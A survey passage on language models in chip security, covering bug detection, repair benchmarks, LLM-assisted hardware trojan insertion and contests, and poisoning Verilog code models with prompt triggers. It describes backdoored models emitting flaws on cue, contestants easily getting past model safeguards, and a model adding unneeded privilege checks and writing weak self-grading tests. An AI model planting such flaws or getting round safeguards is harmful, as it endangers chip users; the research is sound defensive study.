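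The researchers scanned five firmware targets and one RTL target, OpenTitan's top level, which has 100 files and 23,500 lines of SystemVerilog. Project maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. However, 37 of these came from scanning the same firmware with three models, so the total may count the same bug more than once. Only five of the 64 are in RTL code. Each of those five came with a working test, and the RTL scan produced no false reports.

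That scan cost $146 in model use, or about $29 per bug. All five reports were correct, so a reviewer who took 20 minutes per report would spend 20 minutes per real bug, compared with 54 minutes for MARVEL. But five reports is a small sample. A system whose reports were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts.

The tests seem to be good at filtering out false findings. On OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, another open-source root-of-trust project, maintainers confirmed all 15 findings that had a working test and three of the four that didn't. On a third project, Caliptra, maintainers rejected a finding because the real hardware blocks an access that had worked in a test with a software stand-in. A working test can therefore mislead if it simulates part of the system too loosely.

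A reported bug may be real even if no test demonstrates it. A testbench for one module can't demonstrate a bug that appears only in the whole chip, and simulation can't show that a missing protection against voltage tampering matters. MacDonald and colleagues keep such findings open as unverified.

Maintainers' judgements also vary. Several maintainers labelled the same 56 findings in Caliptra's main firmware and agreed about half the time, which is no better than chance by a standard measure. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself, and another to whether the code lacked a required protection. The researchers settled the 26 disputes themselves and judged 20 to be real bugs. When they left out all the disputed findings, Mjolnir still had no false reports with its default model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

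The sceptical reviewer can also dismiss real bugs. In a separate test on known firmware bugs, the auditors found 18 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the review stages then wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied from run to run. Five scans of the same firmware left 25 distinct issues open, and 16 of them appeared in only one scan.

### From planted bugs to unknown ones

A detector has an advantage with a planted bug because the correct version of the design is public. Rostami and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 50 bugs from the three 2025 contests. They gave one detector only the lines that differ between the original and the altered code. Three others got the altered code and could retrieve passages from the original project. One of these could also retrieve the project's change history, and another could also retrieve CWE entries. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the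 detectors found 75–83% of the bugs.

Rostami and colleagues argue that this is not evidence of security reasoning, because a model that retrieves the original code can find the bugs by comparing the two versions. The HMAC bug would show up in that comparison as one missing character. If every difference in a contest design is a planted bug, a detector that flags every difference gets a perfect score. Requiring an explanation of each bug used to prevent this shortcut, but a model can now write a convincing explanation once it knows which line changed.

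A model rewrote parts of the designs to block the shortcut, renaming signals, rearranging logic and adding harmless differences. A formal tool checked that the circuit still did the same thing. Detection accuracy fell by 50% at the 10% setting and by 78.6% when the rewriting was complete. The lost comparison can't explain the whole drop, because one rewriting method deliberately obscures the clues that a piece of code matters for security. A detector that reasoned properly about the code would probably do worse on the rewritten code too.

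A model may not need retrieval to make the comparison, because OpenTitan's code is public and a model that saw it in training may recall how a line should read. Collini and colleagues say that contamination hardly affects MARVEL because the altered Hack@DATE design and its bug list aren't public. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it could still remember the unaltered design. Contamination is a greater risk for SecureRAG-RTL's test set, since it draws on a 2021 contest whose code MITRE uses as an example in its CWE entries.

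Collini and colleagues identified the 39 bugs by comparing the contest design with the original OpenTitan, so their list leaves out any flaw in OpenTitan itself. The reviewers might have marked a correct report of such a flaw as a warning or a hallucination. Mjolnir's five RTL findings, from another part of the chip, show that OpenTitan does have such flaws.

MacDonald and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their test on known bugs. They scanned an older version of Caliptra's firmware containing 34 bugs that the project fixed only after the models' training data ended, and gave the agents no web access or project history. Mjolnir found 10 bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon, while the best single agent found 7 and 12, respectively. Even this test may overstate the detectors' ability, because someone had found each of the 34 bugs by October 2026. It also covers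 only firmware, and the researchers did no equivalent test on RTL code.

Seven of the 34 fixes added hardening, such as erasing secrets after use or reducing side-channel leaks. Mjolnir didn't report the missing hardening in any of the seven cases with either model. The auditors had noticed it in three cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and two with Gemini 4 Argon, but the reviewer agent dismissed them all. Hardware written by models often has this kind of omission. Planted bugs, by contrast, usually change an existing line, which a lint rule or a comparison with neighbouring lines can catch.

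Detectors would also have less documentation to draw on when checking a new design. Design Conductor's agent, for example, worked from a document with no security requirements. MARVEL's supervisor used OpenTitan's documentation to help derive 148 security properties, and Mjolnir uses a written threat model for each project. Without the threat model, Mjolnir's precision on Caliptra's main firmware fell from 100% to 76%.

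The search might be easier in one respect, though, if few people have read the design. Such a design probably has more bugs, and more obvious ones, than OpenTitan, whose maintainers had reviewed its code before Mjolnir found five more bugs there. Each hour of reviewing reports could therefore turn up more bugs. A search that finds nothing would still be weak evidence that the design is safe, since MARVEL missed about half of the planted bugs, including nine of the ten in the memory controller.

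## Can language models repair the security bugs they are shown?

A repair task starts after a person or tool has found a flaw. In the narrowest version, the model receives the faulty lines, some surrounding code and a description of the weakness, often taken from its CWE entry. In the broadest version, it receives a plain-language bug report and the whole project, and has to find the faulty lines itself.

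A repair succeeds if the module still does its job and no longer has the weakness. As with newly generated code, a module can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. One of the modules in *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (Ahmad, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) should accept data from only one authorised user. It checks the user's identity one step too late, so whether a write is allowed depends on who was using the module at the previous clock tick. One model, asked to repair it, returned the two faulty lines unchanged. The result passed the functional testbench but failed the security test, because an intruder could still write in the tick after the authorised user.

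### Deleting the bug and writing the code again

Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, tested whether general code-writing models could repair security bugs zero-shot, meaning without special training. Most of the bugs were in C and Python, but two were in Verilog. In the first (CWE-1271), a register that holds a security setting has no defined value after reset. In the second (CWE-1234), a debug mode overrides a lock. The two Verilog modules were 14 and 17 lines long.

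The simplest of the five prompts left out the faulty code and had the model fill the gap. Two others added a short comment naming the error. The remaining two kept the faulty code as a comment and asked for a fixed version, and one also included an error message.

On the Verilog bugs, the models often did better with less information. For one of the two weaknesses, a version of Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, got 231 of 242 usable designs right with the barest prompt, but only 3 of 246 when the prompt included the faulty code. A later version of Codex did better with the faulty code on the same weakness. With the barest prompt, it produced four usable designs in 250 attempts, and one of them was right. When the prompt included the faulty code, it got 225 of 247 right.

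Pearce and colleagues suggest that in modules this simple, a faulty version may be less probable than a correct one. If so, the models were writing a new module more than repairing the old one, which works only if the remaining code makes the module's purpose clear. Benchmarks still don't distinguish the two well. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026) compared models given a specification and the faulty code with models given only the specification. On 274 failures, the faulty code helped one of six models by 8.5 percentage points and hurt another by 18.3.

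### Joining a detector to a model

Ahmad and colleagues assembled ten security bugs: four based on MITRE's examples, three that they inserted into OpenTitan, and three from the 2021 Hack@DAC chip. For the Hack@DAC bugs, a static detector called CWEAT, which searches the code's structure for suspicious patterns, supplied the location and the CWE number. The researchers supplied the locations of the other seven.

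They tried five levels of help. The table shows what each one told the model about a reset bug.

| Variant | Help given | For the reset bug |
|---|---|---|
| a | None, apart from labels for the bug and the fix | Nothing more |
| b | Description of the bug | A register that holds a security setting has no value at reset |
| c | Description, and a general instruction | Make sure the lock register gets a value at reset |
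| d | Description, and an instruction close to code | Assign 0 to the register when reset is on |
| e | Description, and an example of a similar bug with its fix | A few lines of Verilog, before and after |

Four models each wrote 20 answers for every combination of bug, variant and temperature, a setting that controls how much a model varies its output. Of the 20,000 answers, 6,376 (31.9%) passed both the functional and the security check. The best model, code-davinci-002, succeeded 47.4% of the time, while CodeGen, a much smaller open model, succeeded 6.7% of the time. More explicit help and lower temperatures generally raised the success rates, as did signal names that made the code's purpose obvious. The models succeeded less often when they had to delete a line without replacing it or rebuild a block of code around a missing reset.

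With the best settings for each bug, the success rate was 100% for nine of the ten and 85% for the other. The researchers identified those settings afterwards, from 100 combinations of model, instruction variant and temperature per bug, so a designer with a new bug wouldn't know which to use. For both reset bugs, only instruction variants d and e reached 100%, and writing those instructions requires already knowing the repair.

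### A lock with no reset value

The register below controls a chip's debug port, which is closed when locked is 1.

```verilog
module debug_lock (
  input      clock, reset, write, data,
  output reg locked
);
  always @(posedge clock)
    if (write) locked <= data;
endmodule
```

Boot software closes the port by writing 1 to a register. In a real chip, the uninitialized register can power up as either 0 or 1, so on some power-ups the port is open until the software runs. A test that writes both values and reads them back does not detect this flaw.

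A tempting repair is to give the register a starting value:

```verilog
  output reg locked = 1
```

This version gives locked a starting value of 1, so it would pass a simple test that starts the simulation, turns reset on for a tick and checks that locked is 1. But synthesis tools for manufactured chips generally ignore such starting values, although many FPGAs use them. The register also still doesn't respond to reset, so if software opens the port and the chip then resets without losing power, the port stays open.

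The right repair uses the reset signal:

```verilog
  always @(posedge clock)
    if (reset)      locked <= 1;
    else if (write) locked <= data;
```

To tell the two versions apart, a test can set locked to 0, turn reset on and check that locked returns to 1. The equivalent assertion is "if reset is on, locked is 1 at the next tick", and a formal tool would find a counterexample in the version with the starting value.

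Another wrong repair is to write `locked <= 0` in the reset branch. This gives the register a defined value, so a detector that checks only for missing resets would accept it, but every reset opens the debug port. The safe value depends on how the rest of the chip uses the register. Ahmad and colleagues' model answer sets a register named `locked` to 0 at reset, whereas Pearce and colleagues tested that their lock register was locked after reset.

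Resets also distort the scoring of repairs. Zhu and Ranawat scored the same repairs by simulation and by formal comparison, and in one group of results, giving models a specification appeared to help under one method and hurt under the other. Almost all of the difference came from how each method handled reset and the first clock cycle.

### A loop that writes its own tests

*LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (August 2026) evaluates a loop of detection, model-written tests and repair, using Microsoft Copilot and allowing up to three repairs per design. The researchers ran the loop on 32 single-module designs, 27 with a weakness and five without.

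The reported pass rate was 84% (27 of 32), and among the flawed modules, 24 of 27 passed. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because the model wrote the testbenches that determined a pass, and writing testbenches was what it did worst. Many testbenches didn't establish whether the weakness was present, and some failed to reset the design between tests, so one test affected the next. If a repair changed the module's ports, the model also rewrote the testbench, so the standard for passing could change along with the design.

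Some repairs changed a module's purpose. Without a specification, the model sometimes added privilege checks to modules that didn't need them. It also reported at least one weakness in each of the five clean modules, often because they lacked a lock bit or another optional protection. Two of those modules then failed tests that were themselves faulty. The researchers recognised the mistake and stopped before the repair step, but an agent working alone would have gone on to alter a sound design.

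### Repairing real bugs in whole projects

Larger tests of repair use bugs that human developers have already fixed. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 417 such bugs from six open-source projects. An agent receives a bug report and the project as it stood before the fix, and has up to six hours to change the code. Its patch succeeds if it passes a hidden test that the old code failed.

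When Cui and colleagues published the benchmark in April 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best result, with 70.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 68.1%. None of the seven models solved 45 of the tasks. In October, Du, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair*, reported 80.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash with a new method:

1. The agent turns the bug report into a simulation that fails in the way the report describes, and records the value of the signals at each tick.
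2. It uses a set of query tools to trace the wrong value back through the recording to the logic that produced it.
3. It repairs that logic, looks for connected places that need the same change, and replays the simulation to check that the failure has gone.

The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Project | GPT-5.4, April | DeepSeek V4 Flash alone | DeepSeek V4 Flash with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
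| OpenTitan | 157 of 245 | 148 of 216 | 169 of 216 |
| Ibex | 32 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 30 of 35 |
| CVA6 | 34 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Caliptra | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| XiangShan | 37 of 54 | 29 of 54 | 38 of 54 |
| Rocket Chip | 20 of 32 | 20 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Total | 295 of 417 | 273 of 388 | 312 of 388 |

Du and colleagues left out 29 OpenTitan tasks that they couldn't run. Even if all 29 counted as failures, the new method would score 74.8%, still above the April record. They didn't test newer GPT or Claude models. Some failures come from flaws in the benchmark. In one Ibex task, the hidden test requires three new ports whose names appear only in the test and the official fix, so an agent would have to guess them.

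### General bugs and security bugs

None of these percentages measures how often models repair security bugs. Cui and colleagues sort their tasks into logic errors, departures from the specification, and problems with interfaces, timing, configuration or firmware, with no category for security. The security chips OpenTitan and Caliptra supply 261 of the 417 tasks, but a bug in a security chip isn't necessarily a security bug.

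Du and colleagues' method needs a bug with a visible symptom, because it can't begin until the agent has a run in which the design breaks a stated requirement. A secret left in a register produces such a run only if the bug report says that the register must be cleared; otherwise the recording looks normal. A timing leak would be harder still to handle this way, since no single run is wrong.

The security studies use small modules or bugs whose location the model already knows. Nobody seems to have measured how often current agents repair security bugs in a whole project when given only a bug report.

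### Patches that pass and are still wrong

A wrong repair can pass a weak test. *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026), which covers C code that tools turn into hardware, counts a patch as a genuine repair if it makes the design's own test pass. *Dictionary-Guided Mutation Operators for Automated HDL Repair* (2026) shows the risk with a small state machine whose testbench tries only 39 input combinations. For two of the bugs, an automatic search found patches that differed from the intended fix, and both the patches and the intended fixes passed the testbench.

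Pearce and colleagues found the same problem in software. For eight of 12 real vulnerabilities, the models they tested produced a patch that stopped the program from crashing on the known attack input and still passed the project's own tests. The researchers then read each model's most confident passing patch for each bug and judged 24 of the 38 unreasonable. Some patches introduced bugs that the tests didn't cover.

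Ahmad and colleagues used the detector CWEAT to check the security of repairs to the three Hack@DAC bugs. They counted a repair as secure if CWEAT no longer reported the same weakness in the same place. A separate functional testbench would catch some evasions, such as deleting the register, but it covered only behaviour close to the bug. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether a fix creates a different weakness.

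HWE-Bench can count a patch as successful even if it breaks tests that passed before. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, included such regression tests in a benchmark of 511 tasks and found that agents do break working code. Telling an agent which files contained the bug raised its success rate by only 1.4%, because it damaged files that needed no change. One round of feedback from the testbench raised the rate by 42–45%.

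Agents also make repairs in the wrong place. In an Ibex task about reporting illegal instructions, they edited the controller, where the symptom appears, although the faulty logic was in the instruction fetch stage. In an OpenTitan task, several agents corrected the RTL code but not the register description from which the project generates related files. A security fix made only in generated code would disappear the next time the project regenerated that code.

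### Bugs that nobody reports

Every repair method here must be given the bug's location, a detector's warning, a failed test or a bug report. None of these would be available for the unguarded DMA branch in the write-once register until someone thought to test it.

MARVEL found 19 of 39 planted bugs. If an agent then repaired four in five of those, about 15 would be fixed and 24 would remain, including the 20 that MARVEL missed. The four-in-five rate comes from general bugs and may be too high for security bugs, but even perfect repair of the reported bugs would leave those 20.

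## Can people use language models to plant trojans?

Language models can leave out protections by accident, and they can also add flaws when asked. Researchers and students have used general-purpose models to add flaws to open-source designs. It is less clear how much the models help an attacker, who needs more than the ability to write Verilog.

### What the attacker must already have

The attacker in these studies can already change the chip's code. *Harnessing the Power of General-Purpose LLMs in Hardware Trojan Design* (Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis, 2024) assumes a dishonest employee at a chip design company, who may work on the target design or only have access to the servers that store it. The employee can change the RTL code before synthesis or the finished layout shortly before tape-out.

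*Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) places the attacker at a company that assembles an SoC from blocks made elsewhere. An honest supplier delivers a clean block, and the attacker alters it before synthesis. The synthesis tools and the factory are trustworthy in this scenario.

In both cases, the model mainly replaces knowledge of the particular design. An engineer new to the code would normally have to read much of it to find the lines that enforce a protection, then change them without breaking anything else. Faruque and colleagues argue that integrators rarely have time to understand the blocks they receive, and that a model makes up for this lack of understanding.

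The attacker still has to do the rest of the work. Kokolakis and colleagues assume an attacker who knows logic design, simulation, physical layout and verification, and who can test the altered modules. The change also has to get past colleagues who review the code and a team that verifies the design. It has to survive synthesis, which deletes redundant logic, and the layout still has to meet timing. Someone then has to produce the trigger condition on the finished chip. Neither study tested whether a change would get past a human reviewer.

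### One trojan in a 96-file processor

Kokolakis and colleagues tried five attack scenarios with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three open-source designs. The designs were two encryption blocks, of 1,007 and 2,714 lines, and CVA6, a RISC-V processor that can run Linux, with 28,559 lines in 96 files. In four scenarios, including weakening an encryption block and slowing the processor down, they stopped once the model had found the relevant code and suggested changes. They built and ran only the fifth attack.

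CVA6 was too long for ChatGPT, which the researchers say had a limit of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so they first had to narrow the search to a single file. This is less of a problem with newer models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models in the GHOST study, accepts about two million tokens, and all of CVA6 is probably a few hundred thousand.

The finished trojan lets an ordinary program write to memory reserved for the operating system. Kokolakis and colleagues loaded the altered processor onto an FPGA, started Linux and activated the trojan from such a program. In one test, the program changed data in parts of the operating system that the researchers had written for the test. In the other, it crashed the whole system.

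The trojan uses 30 lookup tables and the processor uses 72,606, so nobody would notice the trojan from the size of the design. It activates when two specific 64-bit values are present at the same time, and a random test has a 1 in 2^128 chance of producing that combination.

Kokolakis and colleagues did not run a detector on the result. A formal tool could have exposed the trojan by checking an assertion that ordinary programs can never write to protected memory, if the tool could finish on a processor of this size.

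The model needed a lot of direction. The researchers chose the attack and the kind of trigger, and getting useful answers for this one trojan took 12 prompts and 11 repetitions. They acknowledge that they tested only one general-purpose model on a small set of designs.

### GHOST's 27 attempts

Faruque and colleagues automated the process to measure its success rate and ran it on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They gave each model three small designs: a 52-line memory controller, a 430-line serial port (UART) and a 768-line AES block. The model had to add three trojans to each design, one that changes what the circuit computes, one that leaks information and one that stops the circuit from working, for a total of nine attempts per model.

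An attempt counted as a success only if it passed four checks in turn. The altered design had to compile, pass its original testbench while the trojan was dormant, misbehave as intended when the trojan was activated, and still do so after synthesis. The table shows how many of the nine attempts were left after each check.

| Model | Compiled | Still worked normally | Trojan activated | Trojan survived synthesis |
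|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

All three models could write code that compiled, but the weaker ones often broke the design's original function or wrote trojans that never activated. With nine attempts each, the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-4 and Llama is too large to explain that way.

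The 14 working trojans were less stealthy than the paper suggests. One GPT-4 trojan made the memory controller 41% larger and another made the serial port 23% larger, though those in the AES block always added less than 0.5%. Four of the 14 depend on a dedicated trigger signal. In the one example that Faruque and colleagues print, the trojan leaks the key through a new output whose name contains the word "trojan", which an engineer connecting the block to the rest of a chip would see.

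Some triggers weren't rare. One trojan in the serial port activates when a particular byte arrives, which random data would produce once in 256 tries on average. The original testbench evidently never sent that byte. Two others activate when a counter reaches one million. If the counter advances on every clock cycle, a simulation running at 100,000 cycles a second would reach that count in ten seconds.

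Faruque and colleagues then ran hw2vec, an open-source machine-learning detector, on the 14 trojans. It missed nine. On the other five, all in the AES block, the researchers stopped it after it had run for four hours on a laptop without producing an answer. They reported that all 14 had evaded it. Missing all nine that it finished checking is still a poor result, since hw2vec had earlier scored 0.926 out of 1 on trojans written by people, on a measure that combines missed trojans with false alarms.

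That earlier score came from Trust-Hub, the public trojan collection. Faruque and colleagues didn't run the detector on human-written trojans for the same three circuits, so we can't tell whether the detector failed because a language model wrote the trojans or because the circuits differed from the detector's training data.

Faruque and colleagues also hand-wrote the testbenches used in the evaluation to activate each trojan. The models' output went no further than a netlist for an open 130-nanometre process.

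### The student contests

CSAW, an annual security event for students held by New York University's Center for Cybersecurity, provides more evidence on how much skill an attacker needs. In its AI Hardware Attack Challenge, teams use generative AI to put flaws into a hardware design and demonstrate them. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* shows that the contest ran in 2023, although a sponsor, NORDTECH (2024), described the 2024 contest as the first.

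In a 2023 competition, teams used language models to add flaws to open-source designs. The altered design had to work in simulation and pass through synthesis, and each team had to submit every prompt and reply. Judges considered how widely the original design was used, how severe the flaw was, how well it was hidden and how much of the work the model had done. Teams earned extra points for showing that existing tests or security scanners missed their flaw. One prize was a free place on a manufacturing run, so a student's trojan could have been built into a physical chip.

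The organisers have since asked the AI to do more of the work, as the rules of the four contests show:

| Year | What teams altered | What the AI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An open-source design of their choice | As much as possible, since this earned credit |
| 2024 | An open-source design, such as OpenTitan | Automate the insertion |
| 2025 | An AES block at three levels of difficulty, and OpenTitan in the final | Complete every challenge, with full logs |
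| 2026 | The FPGA on a teaching board | Write the whole trojan and the attack that uses it |

CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* (2026) forbids people from writing any of the trojan's hardware or the demonstration. Teams don't get the original source code, so they have to work out the design from the file that configures the FPGA. The qualifying round ended on 2 October 2026, and a 24-hour final on the physical boards follows at CSAW.

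Jason Blocklove, a doctoral student at NYU who also organises the contest, studied two years of entries with Hammond Pearce and Ramesh Karri. Their article, *Lowering the Bar*, appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2025, so the two years were presumably 2023 and 2024. According to the engineering school's account of the study on Pearce's NYU Tandon staff page, contestants added flaws to designs including RISC-V processors and encryption hardware. These flaws gave unauthorised access to memory, leaked encryption keys or crashed the system under particular conditions.

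Some teams built tools that analysed a design, chose where to put a trojan and added it without human intervention. These tools produced the most effective entries. Other teams used a model to understand the design and find a suitable place, then had it write what Blocklove calls "relatively simple malicious code". Most models have safeguards against malicious requests, but contestants found them relatively easy to get around.

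Two entries came from undergraduate teams with minimal knowledge of chip design or security. Both produced flaws of medium to high severity on standard scoring systems. The contest's rules mention CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much harm it could cause.

A CVSS score is based on the assumption that the flaw is already in a product. It doesn't measure how hard the flaw was to write or how likely it would be to get through a company's review. A very small change can cause a serious flaw, like the missing exclamation mark in the HMAC block. The undergraduates' scores therefore show that novices can produce a serious flaw with a model's help, but not that the flaw was sophisticated.

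The account also doesn't include the number of novice teams that tried and failed. CSAW (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and 500 finalists across the 12 challenges of 2025 but gives no separate figure for this challenge, so we can't calculate a success rate from the two successes.

NYU's descriptions differ on how well the trojans were hidden. The longer account calls them "hard-to-detect", while a short notice, NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws*, calls them "undetectable". Neither reports a detection rate, and nothing in the account of the study supports "undetectable".

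In the 2025 final, teams had to alter OpenTitan so that it still passed the project's standard tests. According to RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025), the students on one third-place team studied the documentation and code themselves and worked out where a leak might be possible. They used models to draft tests, assertions and small pieces of flawed code, then checked the output by hand. The team found four exploitable bugs and built working trojans. Its members came from research groups at two universities and had a hardware security professor as a mentor, so their result is weak evidence of what novices could do.

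Other successful contestants were specialists too. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025) also lists Md Omar Faruque of New Mexico State University, evidently the lead researcher on GHOST, in third place. CSAW's slides, apparently for the 2023 contest, list Sudipta Paria and Aritra Dasgupta on the second-place team. They seem to be the same people who later wrote about their bug-hunting at Hack@DAC and Hack@CHES.

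### Attack and defence at HOST 2026

Blocklove and Karri also helped to organise a contest at the 2026 IEEE International Symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust (HOST), a research conference in Washington. This one tested detection as well as attack. IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* (2026) sets out two phases of one week each:

1. From 12 to 18 April, each team used a generative AI system to design trojans and put them into a design that the organisers supplied. A person could paste the AI's code into the design but couldn't change it.
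2. From 26 April to 2 May, each team received the other teams' altered designs and had to find the trojans, again using only generative AI.

Both phases required complete logs, including the messages between agents. The organisers' page describes the target as small benchmark circuits in one place and a large open-source project in another, which affects how to interpret any result.

This format could produce better evidence than either GHOST or the CSAW contests. If ten teams took part, nine detectors would examine every trojan, and the organisers could see which trojans evaded most detectors and whether the best attackers were also the best defenders. However, every copy contained trojans, and the teams knew it. The contest therefore could not test how often detectors raised false alarms on clean designs, although the organisers could still have counted the sound lines each detector flagged.

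IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Awards* (2026) names the three winning teams, Probably Secure, Byte by Byte and ASEEC Lab, but doesn't give scores or the number of trojans that teams planted and found. SETH Lab lists another AHA! Challenge at the Design Automation Conference in July 2026, alongside its own contest for autonomous agents, but gives no results.

### Have models lowered the bar?

To test whether models make trojans easier to plant, researchers could ask two groups of people with similar training to plant them in the same design by the same deadline, with only one group allowed to use a model. Reviewers who didn't know which group had produced each design would then look for the trojans. None of these projects made this comparison. The contests couldn't, because every team had to use AI, and neither GHOST nor the CVA6 study measured what a person could do without a model.

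Language models should be compared with earlier tools for inserting trojans as well as with unaided people. Faruque and colleagues list eight such tools, none of which uses a language model, and class seven as automatic. These tools need training, manual configuration or knowledge of where to look. A language model needs only the code and a description in plain English, which is a real advantage for a beginner but a smaller one for a specialist who could already use the older tools.

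The targets also made the task easier. OpenTitan, CVA6 and the other contest designs are public and documented, and the models may have seen their code in training. Kokolakis and colleagues asked the model about CVA6 by name before showing it any of the code. Asking by name would work less well for a company's private processor, although an attacker with access to the files could still give them to the model. Apart from CVA6, the designs in the two studies were small.

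However, the GHOST experiment used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are more than two years old. Repeating it with current models would probably give much higher success rates than in 2024, even on larger designs. The best agents now fix most of the real bugs in HWE-Bench, and fixing a bug without breaking the existing tests takes much the same skill as planting one, since both require finding the right lines in a large project and changing only what is necessary.

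However, a better model doesn't give an undergraduate, or anyone else, access to a chipmaker's code. Most people who can edit that code are engineers who could write a small trojan themselves, so a model would mainly save them time. The person who gains most is probably the employee in Kokolakis and colleagues' scenario, who can reach the files but doesn't know the design. Outsiders can propose changes to open-source hardware more easily, but they have to convince the maintainers who review the changes.

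These studies report no such attack outside research and contests, and Blocklove describes the work as preparation for "problems that don't exist in the real world yet". Human review may be one reason for the lack of reported attacks. The experiments tested this obstacle least, and it is the one most likely to weaken when agents write the design. In a project run like Verkor's, with no human help between requirements and layout, an insider could add a trojan to the RTL code and nobody might read it before tape-out. The agent's own tests would keep passing as long as the trojan stayed dormant.

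## Can a poisoned model write trojans on cue?

An attacker who poisons a model can plant a trojan without the access to the chipmaker's files that an insider would need. The attacker tampers with the examples the model learns from, and the model later adds a flaw when an honest designer asks for an ordinary module. The attacker may never see the design or know which company made it.

### What the attacker controls

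Developers who want a model that writes good Verilog often fine-tune a general one, training it further on pairs of requests and code. Much of that code comes from public repositories, often without thorough checks. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024), the founding study of poisoning attacks on hardware code, assumes an attacker who can put examples into the training data, for instance by owning a GitHub repository or altering a company's internal dataset, but can't control the training process. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and adds that the attacker can't change the tools that later verify the design.

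Ordinary fine-tuning is enough to create the backdoor. For each request x and its code y, training adjusts the model to make y a more probable answer to x. In symbols, it reduces

−Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

summed over all the pairs. Every pair counts in the same way, whoever wrote it. If the requests in a few pairs contain a particular word and the matching code contains a flaw, the model can fit both these pairs and the honest ones by writing the flaw only when the word appears.

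Let M′ be the poisoned model and t the prompt trigger. The attacker wants

M′(x) = malicious code if x contains t, and ordinary code if it doesn't

Real models follow this rule only approximately, so researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's code. They also compare the poisoned model's functional pass rate with that of M, the same model trained without poison. An attack has to do well on both measures, because few people would adopt a model that is noticeably worse at writing Verilog.

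The attacker could also be the model's supplier. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) explains why a design company might run a small fine-tuned model made by someone else. Sending a secret design to a commercial cloud model can breach confidentiality, and cloud services may be too expensive or too slow. Training a specialised model from scratch takes clean data that few companies have. A dishonest supplier controls the whole training process as well as the data, so it is a stronger attacker than the one in *RTL-Breaker*. The customer is in a similar position to a company that licenses a circuit block from a firm it can't fully trust.

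### Five attacks on one small model

Mankali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on Verilog that an earlier project had collected from public sources. They poisoned 4–5% of the examples. Their illustration is a memory module, for which they used 95 clean examples and four or five poisoned ones, so the percentage may apply to each type of circuit and not to the whole collection. They ran five case studies with ten designs each, and the published paper describes one design from each:

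| Where the prompt trigger was | Circuit | What the poisoned model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the request | Adder | A slower type of adder |
| Words in a code comment | Priority encoder, which picks the most urgent of several inputs | A wrong output for one input pattern |
| The module's name | Arbiter, which shares a resource between users | An unfair choice for one pattern of requests |
| A signal's name | Queue | Loss of the data when it has one particular value |
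| A Verilog construct | Memory | A fixed wrong value at one address |

A designer sets off the comment attack by using the trigger words in a request. The model then writes the flaw along with a harmless-looking comment containing those words. The trigger for the last attack is a piece of Verilog syntax that a designer might choose for ordinary technical reasons, so the attack needs no unusual English word.

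Four of the five changes have a trojan trigger as well as a prompt trigger, so the finished circuit misbehaves only under a particular condition. These trojan triggers are easy to hit. The arbiter misbehaves for one of 16 request patterns and the queue for one of 256 data values. A thousand random tests would miss the queue's trigger only about 2% of the time. An agent with a reasonable testbench would therefore catch many of these flaws, although it would have to check the queue's output as well as its input.

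Mankali and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model designers as defenders, and that normal verification would offer some protection. An attacker would need rarer trigger conditions to get past it. The team regards reusing known hardware trojans as trivial and left it out. Known trojans are available, but a model also has to reproduce one correctly inside a design it is writing at the same time. When Faruque and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to add trojans to existing designs, only one of its nine attempts worked after synthesis. Training on examples would probably help, but *RTL-Breaker* doesn't test this for trojans with rare triggers.

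The study also gives no attack success rate. It reports that the poisoned model inserted the malicious logic "systematically and reliably".

### The slow adder

The adder attack is the most unusual of the five because the circuit never gives a wrong answer. To add two binary numbers, a circuit works out a carry for each position, as people do on paper. Let gᵢ be 1 if both bits at position i are 1, and let pᵢ be 1 if exactly one of them is. The carry into the next position is

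cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ)

A ripple-carry adder computes these carries in order, so each position waits for the one before it. A carry look-ahead adder substitutes each formula into the next. For example,

c₂ = g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀) OR (p₁ AND p₀ AND c₀)

Carry look-ahead takes more gates than the ripple method, but no position has to wait for its neighbour. In textbook 16-bit designs, the last carry takes about 32 gate delays with ripple and about five with look-ahead.

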